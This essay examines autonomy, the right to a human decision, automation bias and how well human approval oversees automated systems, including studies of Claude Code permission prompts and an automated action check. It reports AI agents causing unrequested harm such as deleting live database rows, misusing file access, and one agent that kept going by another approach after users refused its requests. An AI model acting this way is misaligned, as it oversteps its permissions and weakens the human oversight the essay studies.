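People can bind themselves against their own later wishes. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Once the song began, he could do almost nothing he wanted, but he was tied up because of a wish he endorsed. Asking for his approval to keep him tied up would have defeated the purpose. Sometimes, though, the later wish should take priority. If a customer's car breaks down and she needs $200 from her savings plan to get to work, a plan that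 refuses to release the money follows a wish she no longer has. A one-day delay on withdrawals might prevent impulsive spending while still letting her pay for the repair.

Delegation is less clearly autonomous when a person has no real alternative. If Sarah could not possibly find time to shop, her request to John may not have been voluntary. Prunkl answers that dependence is compatible with autonomy if it is legitimate and morally defensible, since everyone depends on other people and on technologies such as electricity. Whether dependence meets that standard is still open to argument when every lender in town requires applicants to accept automatic processing.

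Sarah's consent also covers only her own groceries. Prunkl discusses a proposal by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls that humans should choose which decisions to delegate and be able to reverse that choice. She notes that "humans" could mean users, operators or citizens. If the bank chooses to delegate loan decisions, the applicant has not made that choice. Prunkl accepts that automated loan decisions can seriously limit applicants' options, but attributes the harm to how people use the systems rather than to the systems' autonomy. This seems right for the applicant, who would lose the same option if an officer refused her. It is less convincing for the officer, who loses a decision precisely because the software now acts without the officer's approval.

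### How recommendations steer people

A system can also leave every decision to a person and still strongly influence what they choose. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, calls this digital guidance, in which the system's suggestions push the person in the direction its designer prefers. For example, a search engine's user is free to look through hundreds of thousands of results, but is likely to visit only those on the first page or two.

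Guidance of this kind is a nudge, meaning it changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or greatly changing economic incentives. A speed hump is a nudge that is the same for every driver, including one in an ambulance. If a driver ignores a turn suggested by a navigation app, however, the app calculates a new suggestion from the car's position and live traffic data. Yeung calls such personalised and constantly updated guidance a "hypernudge", and stresses that one company can apply it to millions of people at once.

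One lender publishes a rule that repayments may not exceed 40% of an applicant's income, and its software automatically refuses anyone over the limit. Another lender leaves every decision to its customers, but its app offers each of them expensive loans at the hour and in the wording they are most likely to accept. The first lender is at level 7 and the second is at level 4. Yet an applicant can read the 40% rule, pay off another debt to meet it, or campaign against it, while the second lender's customers can't easily respond in these ways to an influence they don't know about.

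On Dworkin's account, the second lender is the greater threat, because it may give customers a motive they would reject if they knew where it came from. On Raz's account, both lenders pose some threat, since the first closes an option and the second interferes with independence. Prunkl gives a similar example of steering, in which social media recommendations keep people on a platform longer than they would approve of if they had the chance to reflect.

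Automated systems can steer people without manipulating them. A driver who asks a navigation app for the fastest route and gets it has received help with her own goal. According to Yeung, critics complain that some nudges serve illegitimate purposes, and that even well-meant ones show disrespect if they work by exploiting weaknesses in people's reasoning. Neither complaint need apply to the navigation app. A rough test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the person knew the reason for it. A driver who learns that the app suggested a road because it is quicker still has reason to take it, but a loan offer made late at night because the customer tends to say yes then would probably fail if the lender explained the timing.

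### The argument for a right to a human decision

The loan applicant did not delegate the decision, and she may have no other lender. One proposal for protecting people like her is a right to a human decision, and European data protection law already contains a qualified version of it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the moral case for such a right against the state, in matters such as bail and welfare, and rejects it. The argument for the right can be set out as follows:

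1. When a decision seriously affects someone's life, they have a claim on how others reach it as well as on the result.
2. That claim includes an accurate decision, a chance to be heard, reasons, and attention to their own case.
3. A human can meet this claim, but a machine deciding alone cannot.
4. A right that each person can invoke is a good way to secure the claim, at an acceptable cost to everyone else.
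5. Therefore people have a right to a human decision.

Huq asks what would count as a human decision. People choose a system's goals and training data, so every machine decision has some human element. The right to a human decision is therefore meaningful only if it requires human judgment after the machine has classified the particular person. An officer could supply that judgment when approving the refusal at level 5 or when hearing an appeal after an automatic refusal.

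Most of Huq's objections concern the third and fourth premises. He argues that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do, and that human review can add errors. Studies of probation officers found that risk assessments became less accurate overall when officers overrode them. Huq also compares the US federal sentencing guidelines to a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from the guidelines in 2005, the length of a sentence depended more on which judge a defendant got.

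The case for a right to be heard is stronger. Huq takes it from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who describes how Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was found only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right to review would help undeserving claimants as well as people like Taylor, since reviewers have no easy way to tell true stories from false ones. The people who appeal may also be richer and better informed rather than the most wronged. If the law limits which facts count, a claimant's other facts can't change the result. And if the software lacks relevant information, the agency should improve it for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time.

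These replies do not fully answer Taylor's case. The agency had applied its rules to false information about her, and she was well placed to know it was false. She was not asking the agency to consider an unusual fact outside its rules. An agency that wants to fix its data for everyone must first find the errors, and complaints are one way to find them. Huq accepts that individual reviews, alongside audits, might help diagnose problems in a system.

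He also doubts that people get more respect from a human than from a machine. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who takes a dislike to her, and she would avoid that if a machine decided. Yeung takes the opposite view in a later chapter, quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2021). She warns that algorithmic decisions may violate people's right to dignity and respect even when they cause no material harm. Both could be right about different people, which would support letting people choose whether a human or a machine decides.

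Huq points out that officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a machine's decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they designed it. But those reasons explain only why the bank has a 40% rule. The applicant also needs to know why the bank thinks she is over 40%, or she can't show that it has her income wrong.

Human decisions can also lack individual attention, because an officer who predicts that a borrower will default relies on generalisations just as a machine does. Huq distinguishes prediction from finding out what someone did. In Huq's example, a laptop screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who looks at the screen and sees blue has evidence that depends on its actual colour, while Huq, who is out of the room, can only guess from the odds. Similarly, a bank might use statistics to predict that an applicant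 will default, but it should not conclude from statistics alone that she forged her payslip. Huq accepts that this distinction could rule out some machine decisions, but not that it supports a general right to a human decision, because most current government uses of machine decisions involve prediction.

Huq disputes the fourth premise. He argues that scattered individuals are badly placed to correct a whole system or resist a powerful agency, and that frequent audits would do more. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that uses sound data and meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. He would also keep machines out of decisions that depend on moral judgment or for which there is nothing suitable to measure. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq's view that people should insist on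 better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq's exception for moral judgments narrows this disagreement, but it leaves open how many decisions are moral. For example, a bank deciding whether to lend $15,000 to a first-time business owner has to choose how much risk to take, even though the decision may look like a pure prediction.

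As a compromise, Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules that govern whole systems. This right would not require a human in every case, so it avoids Huq's objection to adding human error everywhere. His worries about who appeals, and how truthfully, still apply.

### A clerk and a program with the same rule

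Suppose a clerk and a program both apply the 40% rule, and both refuse an applicant whose repayments would take 43% of her income. If the clerk cannot make exceptions, a right to the clerk's decision seems to give her only a person to talk to. If the clerk can make exceptions, the two procedures differ despite giving the same result this time, because the clerk could have noticed that one of her debts ends next month and made an exception. So the right is valuable mainly when it gives her access to someone with discretion. Discretion also produced the differences between judges after 2005.

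Now suppose the clerk always follows the program. Nevada has planned a system for unemployment benefits that could come close to this. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) quotes a description of the plan, in which an AI tool reads hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommends whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and either signs it or revises it. If the referee revises it, the state agency investigates the discrepancy. The stated aim is to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes.

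This is formally level 5, but a referee can agree just by signing, while disagreeing requires rewriting the draft and prompts an investigation. If a referee signed every draft, claimants would get the program's decisions under a human's name. They would not know that no human had judged their cases, whereas they would know this if the decisions were openly automatic. A right to a human decision therefore protects the person affected only if the human is free to disagree and has time to check whether they should.

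### How the people affected judge these systems

Shany (2023) uses the right to a human decision as a test case for how new human rights gain recognition, and finds that political support is one factor. Experiments show how much people want what this right would protect, though they can't settle whether people have it.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied at random in who decided, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and which safeguards they offered. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a participant would choose a system.

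| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, compared with AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, compared with AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
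| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

Having a human make the decision therefore influenced applicants' choices about as much as a large cut in errors did. Their preference was too strong to dismiss as little more than an "aesthetic preference", which is what Huq suggests the demand for human review might be. Huq was writing about how people deal with the state, however, while these applicants were judging employers.

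Participants valued an appeal about as much when the system's error rate was 10% as when it was 30%, and the same was true of the audit and the option to ask for a human. They therefore seemed to want safeguards for more than correcting mistakes, since otherwise they should have valued an appeal more when the system made more errors. This fits the relational view that people want to be treated as someone with standing. Wang and colleagues point out that it could also mean that people trust appeals less as a system gets worse.

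The second row of the table is harder to explain. Participants liked the shortlist almost as much as having a human decide every case, even though the decision is automatic for applicants left off it. Perhaps they imagined themselves among those who passed, or paid more attention to the words "human decides" than to whom the human would decide about. Either way, employers could win approval for involving a human even if no human considers many of the applicants.

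The choices were hypothetical, and the safeguards came without the delay and effort of a real appeal. Participants couldn't reject both systems. Wang and colleagues describe earlier studies with mixed results. In one, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. In another, adding a human supervisor to an automated loan decision did not affect how fair people thought the decision was. Wang and colleagues think their result may differ partly because the human in their study made the decision instead of only supervising it.

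According to a review cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people judge humans and algorithms similarly on mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but consider algorithms less fair than humans at hiring and evaluating work.

These preferences may not last. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising today may seem ordinary to the next generation, and The Regulatory Review expects that people may in time call for AI to make government decisions. If preferences change because the systems have treated people well, that would be a good reason to drop the demand for a human. But people also stop wanting things they can't get, so the demand could fade just because a human decision is no longer available.

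### Whether a public can hand over its decisions

Citizens can collectively lose the power to govern themselves even if they keep all their private choices. IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging* warns that people may become subjects of algorithmic government without meaningfully creating or controlling it.

In November 2026, leaders of the AI industry argued openly about whether humans should hand authority to AI. Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believed humans would and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep control. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reported that Anthropic disputed this and said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had consistently supported human oversight. Days earlier, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had written that people should not accept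 a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency was "a terrible sales pitch".

Dario Amodei said it was absurd to claim that he favoured surrendering human free will. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full, he distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wrote that the old argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", and that people should not let AI govern even if it would govern better, because legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency.

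He thought automating tasks could save many lives, but that society might want limits where AI builds its own successors or eliminates jobs too quickly. He also thought people may prefer to keep doing some things themselves. He added that his rivals repeat slogans about human control while selling products that are just as automated.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites two earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief. In February 2026 he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which could refer to tasks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders who order humans around. This prediction is harder to place on the task side of his distinction, although making it does not mean he endorsed it.

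Amodei's distinction is about what is being decided, which the level of automation doesn't capture. A self-driving car may act without anyone's approval, but it doesn't govern anyone. If a legislature passed every AI-drafted law unread, humans would be approving each law but doing very little of the governing. The distinction is less clear for a system like Nevada's. Deciding one unemployment claim is a task, but Huq notes that when an algorithm applies a broad standard to thousands of cases, its results can become detailed rules. If no elected or accountable person reviews those rules, deciding claims has become a way of governing.

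Self-government can also lead to worse outcomes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. People made the decisions instead, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. By Amodei's principle, the residents were entitled to make that choice, even though it probably left some of them with bad pipes for longer.

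Amodei would like AI to help citizens govern by gathering their opinions and helping them reach consensus. That would keep the AI in an advisory role, with humans making every political decision. But Yeung's concern about steering also applies to advisory systems, because a system that selects which arguments each citizen sees could influence the result of a vote.

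## When human approval is a real decision

A Nevada referee who is free to reject the software's recommendation may still sign it without noticing a mistake. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Following a wrong output is an error of commission. The bank's analyst makes one by approving a block on a card even though the file shows that the customer called last week to say she was going abroad. Missing a problem the system didn't flag is an error of omission, such as overlooking a theft because the software rated the payment as safe.

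An approval step can prevent errors of commission but not errors of omission, because the reviewer sees only the blocks that the software proposes. To find the thefts it misses, the bank would need someone to check payments that the software let through, perhaps a random sample.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Psychologists first measured both kinds of error in flight simulators. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid noticed 97%. Students with the aid also followed instructions that contradicted the gauges, which were always accurate. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported similar errors among professional pilots a year earlier.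 Pilots who received a false fire warning shut down the engine, although their other instruments showed no fire.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this research and explained the errors mainly by attention. People with several things to do give less attention to the task that a machine usually gets right, and less still when their workload is heavier. The review found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it.

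A good record also makes checking feel pointless. Suppose the bank's software is wrong about one block in 200, and a proper check takes five minutes. An analyst who checks every block will work for almost 17 hours, on average, to find one mistake. By approving everything unchecked, the analyst would be right 99.5% of the time, finish sooner, and might not hear about a mistake for weeks.

This kind of trust can form within a single session. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced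 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary practice.

People follow bad advice from other people too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to over-rely on advice, and replacing the software with a human adviser would not necessarily fix it.

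### Approving an AI agent's commands

The largest recent test of human approval involves Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before many of its actions. In August 2026 its maker, Anthropic, began replacing those prompts with an automated check that allows actions that appear safe and blocks those that appear risky. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

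A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused only six that the check allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction.

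| | The check blocked it | The check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, the automated check alone let 116 dangerous commands through, and adding a person would have reduced that only to 110. People were a poor backup because they caught about 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

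Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the natural explanation, though the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been faster clickers from the start. Fatigue can't explain everything, because even early on the testers approved about five dangerous commands in six.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions, so it had an interest in this result. The testers may also have been careless because they worked in an environment built for the study, with no projects of their own to lose. A developer protecting a company's live database might read more closely. Software that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the check's 89% means little without the share of safe commands it also blocks, which Anthropic did not publish with the result.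 That omission does not affect the human figure, which is low by any standard.

In an outside commentary, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour. He pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting malicious instructions.

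In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if only 2% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no. They may review plans more carefully because a plan is a single readable proposal about what they want done, whereas a prompt may be one of dozens of technical commands in an afternoon. Plans may also need changing more often, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure attention alone.

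Many users avoid the prompts by giving standing permission instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic compared actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

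This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their mode instead of being randomly assigned one. People who chose the automated check may have had different skills or safer projects. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode would look safer even if it wasn't.

The people in Yan's experiment who had to approve every action did much better, blocking more than half of the overreach. But judging 18 requests in plain language is much easier than judging a long series of technical commands. The two studies differ in too many ways to say how much of the gap this explains.

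### How developers say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so alike that "after that, I stopped caring". Another described not reading anything when they had three hours to deliver a piece of work.

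In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests more carefully when these would write or delete files or gain wider system privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. This is sensible, but it works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. The survey also relied on volunteers' own accounts, which probably overstate how careful they are. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, whereas the paid testers, who were a different group, let most of the dangerous commands through.

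A request for approval often doesn't contain enough information for the user to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt was uninformative. Prompts usually show a command and not its effects, so a request to run a project's setup script looks routine even though approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. People post reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports show some of the ways review fails but not how often it works.

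### When clinicians get wrong advice

Wrong advice from medical AI makes clinicians less accurate, even in judgments they have trained for years to make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians chose which of three treatments, if any, each patient needed. They handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of three common causes of breathing trouble.

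Clinicians made the right treatment choice 50% of the time when they saw AI estimates that were nearly all wrong, compared with 62% without AI on the same kind of decision. With the estimates, they gave more unnecessary treatments (55% against 40%) and withheld more necessary ones (41% against 31%). Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter, though the study was too small to test that difference properly.

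Basic training in AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

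The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so if they did equally well on those, the loss on the three cases with flawed advice was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

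A reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI recommendation might have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. In 120 readings where the AI displayed a wrong diagnosis, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it 93 times. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the problem, because in 81 of them the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist was right without the AI but adopted its wrong diagnosis.

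Those 12 cases are still at least 31% of the diagnoses that pathologists got right without AI, since at most 39 of the 120 can have been right. Across all 5,264 readings with AI, 477 changed from wrong to right, so the tool did far more good than harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, likewise found that AI generally improved performance, but that wrong advice overturned correct independent judgments at a rate of 7%.

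Radiologists were better at rejecting mistakes in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The experiment randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). When GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning were both wrong, they gave the same diagnosis only 30.4% of the time.

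Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation matched wrong advice about as rarely, 30.6% of the time when the brief explanation was wrong too. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the short answer), so some of the gain may have come from better advice. In cases where every format was correct or every format was wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference.

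The third format was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists matched that choice 80.0% of the time. Doctors learn to think in such lists, which might be expected to encourage them to consider alternatives, but perhaps a ranked list looks as though someone has already weighed them.

All these clinicians were working on test cases. A randomised trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is some evidence that physicians keep using their own judgment at work, although the trial did not test what they do when the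 chatbot is wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

An approval is a real decision if the reviewer would probably have refused a wrong proposal. This requires the reviewer to be able to notice the mistake and be willing to act on it. The experiments suggest several conditions for this, and the law may set further requirements for human review.

There have to be few enough requests for a person to check each one properly. If a proper check takes five minutes, an analyst with five hours for reviews can judge 60 blocks a day. If the software proposes 600, each gets 30 seconds, and the bank has in effect decided that most will get no proper check. The bank would do better to have the analyst review the 60 that matter most and to acknowledge that the rest are automatic. People would then have to monitor the automatic blocks in other ways, which is also difficult. The relevance of the requests matters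 as well as their number, since Claude Code's users are far more likely to refuse a plan than a single command.

The reviewer also has to see what will happen if they approve. An analyst can learn very little about the consequences from a prompt that reads "Fraud score 0.91. Block card?" The prompt would be more useful if it added that the customer is abroad, has no other card with the bank, and told the bank about her trip. Olson and Sarter's pilots had the skill and authority to refuse, but they missed side effects that their displays did not show clearly.

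Some of the approver's evidence must come from outside the system. Suppose the software is wrong about 5% of cases and an analyst working alone is wrong about 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same case only 0.5% of the time (5% × 10%). If the analyst is wrong in every case that the software gets wrong, this rises to 5%, and the analyst catches none of the software's mistakes. An analyst who sees only the software's score and reasons will miss nearly all of its mistakes, while one who phones the customer will catch more of them. Even separate judgments can both be wrong, as the AI's and the unaided pathologist's were on 81 lung readings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check independently.

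In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists abandon correct judgments more often, but it appeared to make the errors more severe when they did. Pathologists who were more experienced or more confident in their own ability relied less on the system, which fits the better results of Dratsch's most experienced radiologists. Skill reduces automation bias without removing it, and a bank can't expect a new clerk to overrule software built to outperform its senior analysts.

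Finally, refusing should be no more of a burden on the reviewer than approving. Nevada's planned system fails this condition because it investigates disagreements. There is less evidence for this condition than for the others, because none of these experiments varied the burden of refusing. Still, an analyst seems unlikely to refuse a doubtful block if refusing means writing a report and missing a daily target. One simple fix is to ask for a short reason for either decision.

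An agent must also abide by a refusal. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, an agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between "don't do this" and "don't pursue this approach at all".

### Which remedies work

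A popular remedy is to have the reviewer commit to a view first, so that they have an independent answer to compare with the machine's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 designed for joint diagnosis. Some physicians wrote down their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's first. The AI could then set out where the two assessments agreed and disagreed.

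| Arrangement | Average diagnostic score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physician commits to a view, then sees the AI's | 82% |
| Physician sees the AI's view first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with AI than without it, whether they saw its view first or committed to their own first. Committing first brought no advantage. The three-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher than those who committed first, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. Physicians who committed first improved on those decisions in 52 cases after seeing the AI's view and got worse in 12.

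The result is weaker evidence against the remedy than it appears. Everett and colleagues put no deliberate errors in the AI's advice, and the AI did better on average than the physicians, so there was little bad advice for an independent opinion to protect against. The second opinion also wasn't very independent. The AI received the physician's answers along with the case, and in a sample of these cases its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A better test would include some wrong advice and collect both opinions separately before either side saw the other's answer.

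Withholding doubtful advice had mixed results. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, half the clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of predictions likely to mislead them. Their accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and 62% without AI. They gave unneeded treatments at about the normal rate again, but withheld 42% of needed treatments, as many as clinicians who saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't. A fraud analyst could make the same mistake about a payment that arrives without a score.

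Telling reviewers where to look seems more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to receive ChatGPT's recommendations either alone or with ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and a traffic-light-style rating of each recommendation. The rating combined the assessments of three AI models from different families. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors.

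Physicians with these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case signal. If the signal produced most of the improvement, the remedy was partly a second automated check, which would fail wherever all the models made the same mistake. The check may still make good use of a reviewer's limited attention by directing it to the cases where the models disagree.

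Zhong and colleagues propose that users review an AI agent's actual changes to files at the end of a task instead of approving commands in advance. The computer would hold the changes in a form that the user can undo. It would still ask before the agent opened sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. Users would get fewer requests and could see the effects of what they approve, though they might approve a long list of changes without reading it, too.

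Turning a user's repeated answers into standing rules, as Yan suggested, carries a different risk. Salerno and colleagues warn that users may keep approving because they are tired or facing a deadline, so repeated approval alone shouldn't count as a preference. To address this, a system could propose each rule openly and ask once, when the user isn't busy, with examples of what the rule would permit.

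Organisations using any of these designs still need to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. They can do this as the vendor did with its testers, by occasionally inserting a proposal they know is wrong and making sure that nothing happens if someone approves it. Suppose a bank inserts 40 such proposals over a few months and its analysts refuse 34. Their catch rate is 85%, with a plausible range of about 71% to 93%. The bank could have learned almost nothing about this from the share of all proposals they approve. The planted mistakes need to resemble real ones, or analysts will learn to recognise the test. The bank should also tell analysts that it does this, because that is fair and because analysts who expect to meet a mistake this week have a reason to keep looking.

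## What happens to people who supervise automatic systems

Suppose the bank stops requiring approval and lets its software block cards by itself, at level 7. The analyst's job changes from judging proposals to watching for signs that the software has gone wrong, working out what the fault is, and taking over until somebody fixes it. On most nights there is no fault, so the analyst just watches.

People who monitor an automatic system instead of running it are often slower to notice when it fails and less able to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. One cause is poor situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an analyst supervising software that blocks payment cards would need to see that blocks have doubled since midnight, realise that the software is misreading a new type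 of card terminal, and expect thousands of customers to be without a working card by morning. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better situation awareness tend to perform better, though the link is moderate.

Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground. The ship lost its GPS signal, and its navigation system began estimating the position from speed and heading instead. The electronic chart still showed the ship on course while it drifted many miles away. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, despite signs from nearby boats, lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water. They could have taken over at any time but didn't know they needed to.

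### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, gives the classic explanation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, usually monitoring and taking over in abnormal conditions. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has probably gone wrong with the process. But skills fade without use, and an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Inexperienced operators tend to overshoot and correct repeatedly when they move a process to a new setting, which experienced operators can do smoothly.

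Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act within seconds doesn't have time to do that.

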